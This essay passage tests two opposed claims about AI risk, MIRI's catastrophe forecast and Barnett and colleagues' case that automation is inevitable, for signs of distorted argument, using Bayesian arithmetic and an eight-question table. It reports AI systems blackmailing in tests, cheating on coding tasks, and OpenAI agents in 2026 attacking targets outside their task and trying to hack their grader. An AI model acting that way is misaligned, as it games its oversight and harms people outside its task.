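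It is also a good sign when opponents agree on a test in advance, as Harris and Chagnon did over the Yanomamö diet, or when people publicly score their own predictions, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did for "AI 2027". But people can choose easy predictions to score, and some predictions are hard to score.

In September 2026, Amodei worried that within 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If no such attack has happened by September 2027, we won't know whether he was wrong, because agents could have the ability without having used it. He and his critics could make his claim testable by agreeing on a test of that ability.

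### What one sign is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much to conclude from a warning sign. Suppose politics has distorted 100 of 300 disputes, and a sign appears in 60% of the distorted disputes and 30% of the sound ones. The sign then appears in 60 distorted disputes and 60 sound ones, so finding it raises the probability of distortion from 33% to 50%. Looking for it and not finding it lowers the probability to 22%, because 40 distorted disputes and 140 sound ones lack the sign. Nobody has measured these rates for real disputes.

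Each such sign doubles the odds of distortion, so three independent ones would raise its probability from 33% to 80%. But signs from one author are rarely independent. The length and audience of a short popular article may lead its writer to run several claims together, rely on a weak analogy and leave out what would change their mind. Suppose that among disputes with one sign, a second appears in 80% of the distorted ones and 70% of the sound ones. The second sign then raises the probability of distortion only from 50% to 53%.

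### Two claims about AI

Readers can ask the same eight questions about claims from opposed sides of the AI debate. One is that rivalry makes slowing down impossible. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argued that any nation that does not adopt AI will quickly fall far behind, so full automation is inevitable. They work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting readers to apply for a job there.

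The other claim is that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) holds that human extinction is the default outcome unless governments halt development. Its research leaders put the probability at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, made the case to a wider audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

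| Question | Barnett and colleagues on rivalry | MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares on catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Do they test unwelcome evidence more strictly? | Yes | Partly |
| Is the result at the edge of the plausible range? | Cannot be judged, as they give no estimate | Yes, compared with surveys |
| Do they judge evidence differently for different audiences? | Cannot be judged | Cannot be judged |
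| Do they bundle separate claims? | Yes | Partly |
| Do they rely on a weak doctrine? | Yes | Partly |
| Do they fail to say what would change their minds? | Yes | Yes, according to critics |
| Do they object to consequences instead of errors? | Not found | Not found |
| Do they offer motive as a refutation? | Not found | Only a hint |

Barnett and colleagues claim that full automation is both inevitable and desirable. *Water Above the Ocean*, which largely agrees with them that technology shapes societies, criticizes them for arguing at length for inevitability but giving the benefits only a paragraph and a half, without evidence. The missing evidence matters because they want to speed automation up, and if automation were inevitable but harmful, delaying it would still be worthwhile.

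Barnett and colleagues also claim less than their essay's title suggests. They allow that delaying or regulating a technology "may be possible" and say only that we cannot give it up entirely, so they do not show that slowing down is impossible. Other opponents of a slowdown make different claims, and evidence for one claim may not support the others. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its advantage over China. Mark Zuckerberg thought a slowdown unnecessary because market forces would make companies build safe models, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*.

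The case for catastrophe also combines several claims. A review in Lawfare divided it into three open questions: how hard it is to align AI with human intentions, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one. If catastrophe requires a bad answer to all three, and each bad answer has a probability of 80% given the ones before it, the probability of catastrophe is 51%. To reach 90%, each would need to be about 97% likely. This arithmetic can mislead too, because there may be several routes to catastrophe, and anyone can make a forecast look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for more than one of the steps, so the table entry is only "partly".

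Barnett and colleagues accept historical cases that suit their argument much more easily than cases that don't. They explain away the decline of nuclear power in the United States by saying that other fuels can replace it, and the absence of human cloning by saying that any advantage would take decades. Both explanations are reasonable. But Barnett and colleagues count the licensing of printing presses as a failure because it did not stop the growth of Protestantism, which is different from failing to slow the spread of printing. They also count Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery as a failure because people smuggled the designs abroad, without asking how long the ban delayed other countries.

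Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, found that Yudkowsky and Soares treat evidence in a similarly uneven way. The two writers cite blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks and other bad behaviour as evidence that AI systems have alien drives, but they call friendly behaviour noisy evidence because companies train for it. This is partly justified, because an AI trained to seem friendly will probably seem friendly whatever its goals, while bad behaviour that appears despite the training is more informative. But Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and cheating are also human behaviours, so a model that had learned from human writing might show them without having any alien drives.

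Each side relies on a doctrine that is weaker than its main claim. Barnett and colleagues believe that the course of civilisation is already fixed. As evidence, they cite inventions that different people made independently, such as the modern method of smelting aluminium, which an American and a Frenchman both discovered in 1886. Such cases show that stopping one inventor may not stop an invention, but not that an agreement binding every inventor would fail, because nobody had tried to make one. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago rejects this total determinism and argues that societies can develop some technologies ahead of others.

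Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to natural selection, which nobody could have expected to produce a taste for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues answer that natural selection can change only the genome, while training adjusts every part of the network that determines an AI's behaviour. This is a good objection, but the case for catastrophe does not depend entirely on the comparison. As a reader of their article pointed out, a superintelligence with ordinary human selfishness could be dangerous too. The fear of falling behind China could also deter governments from slowing down, even if the future is not fixed.

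Barnett and colleagues mainly object that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is unfalsifiable, because it explains data afterwards without making clear predictions in advance. Another reader replied that some dangers will not appear until AI systems are very capable. If so, years of good behaviour are only weak evidence against catastrophe, but there is also less evidence to justify putting the probability of catastrophe above 90%.

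Seven weeks before making this objection, Barnett and colleagues published their own essay on inevitability without saying what would change their minds. They wrote that attempts to steer technology "will only delay the inevitable", and by that wording even a fifty-year ban would be just a delay. But they also proposed that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick, overwhelming advantages, and historians can test that general rule.

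MIRI's figure of over 90% is far above the median of 5% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers and the 20% that the concerned group of forecasters reached that year. An outlying estimate can still be right. Most researchers, for example, expected AI to take much longer than it did to solve very hard mathematical problems.

Neither side's main argument depends on its opponents' motives. Yudkowsky and Soares hint at a motive when they write that AI companies are "eager" to promote the theory that making AI nice is easy. Barnett and colleagues compare the two writers' methods to theology, but also say it would be unfair to dismiss them simply as religious leaders. Others were less careful. Fortune reported that when Besiroglu announced Mechanize, the executive director of the campaign group PauseAI US replied, "You are a traitor." Donald Trump called people who wanted to slow AI down a negative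 force, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026).

Readers cannot tell from published texts whether either side judges its evidence more cautiously in private than it does in print, or how it would have treated the same evidence if it had supported a different conclusion. The answers about Yudkowsky and Soares are also less certain because they rest largely on quotes selected by Barnett and colleagues, and critics seldom quote passages that weaken their own case.

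None of the eight answers shows whether either claim about AI is true. Readers need evidence about AI and governments to judge that. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their AI were equally capable. On those figures, the American company could slow to about 53% of full speed and still keep up with its Chinese counterpart. Parrack recognises that this might not hold if China pooled its computing power or if export controls collapsed.

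Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Even if Salib is right, a deal on other terms may be possible.

The hacking by OpenAI's agents in 2026 is relevant to the risk of catastrophe but hard to interpret. Amodei says the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them, and Parrack reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Yudkowsky and Soares could cite this as evidence that training produces goals nobody wanted. Barnett and colleagues could answer that in 2025 they had named reward hacking, in which an AI games its measure of success, as one of the most plausible risks. Such incidents do little to decide between the two theories, because both make them fairly likely.

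### Testing one's own side first

Anyone can use a list like this to discredit an opponent. If each of the eight signs appeared independently in 30% of sound texts, an accuser would find at least one sign in 94% of them. Anyone who applies the list to an opponent's text should therefore first apply it to a similar text they agree with, and publish both results.

Testing their own side first also shows them roughly how often each sign appears in work they consider sound. They need to know this before they can treat the sign as evidence. If it appears in six of ten texts on each side, they have no reason to count it against their opponents. Since people may be lenient with texts they like, an opponent should choose which of their side's texts to test and check the answers. In November 2025, an opponent of Barnett and colleagues could have chosen their October essay and asked them what observation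 would prove it wrong.
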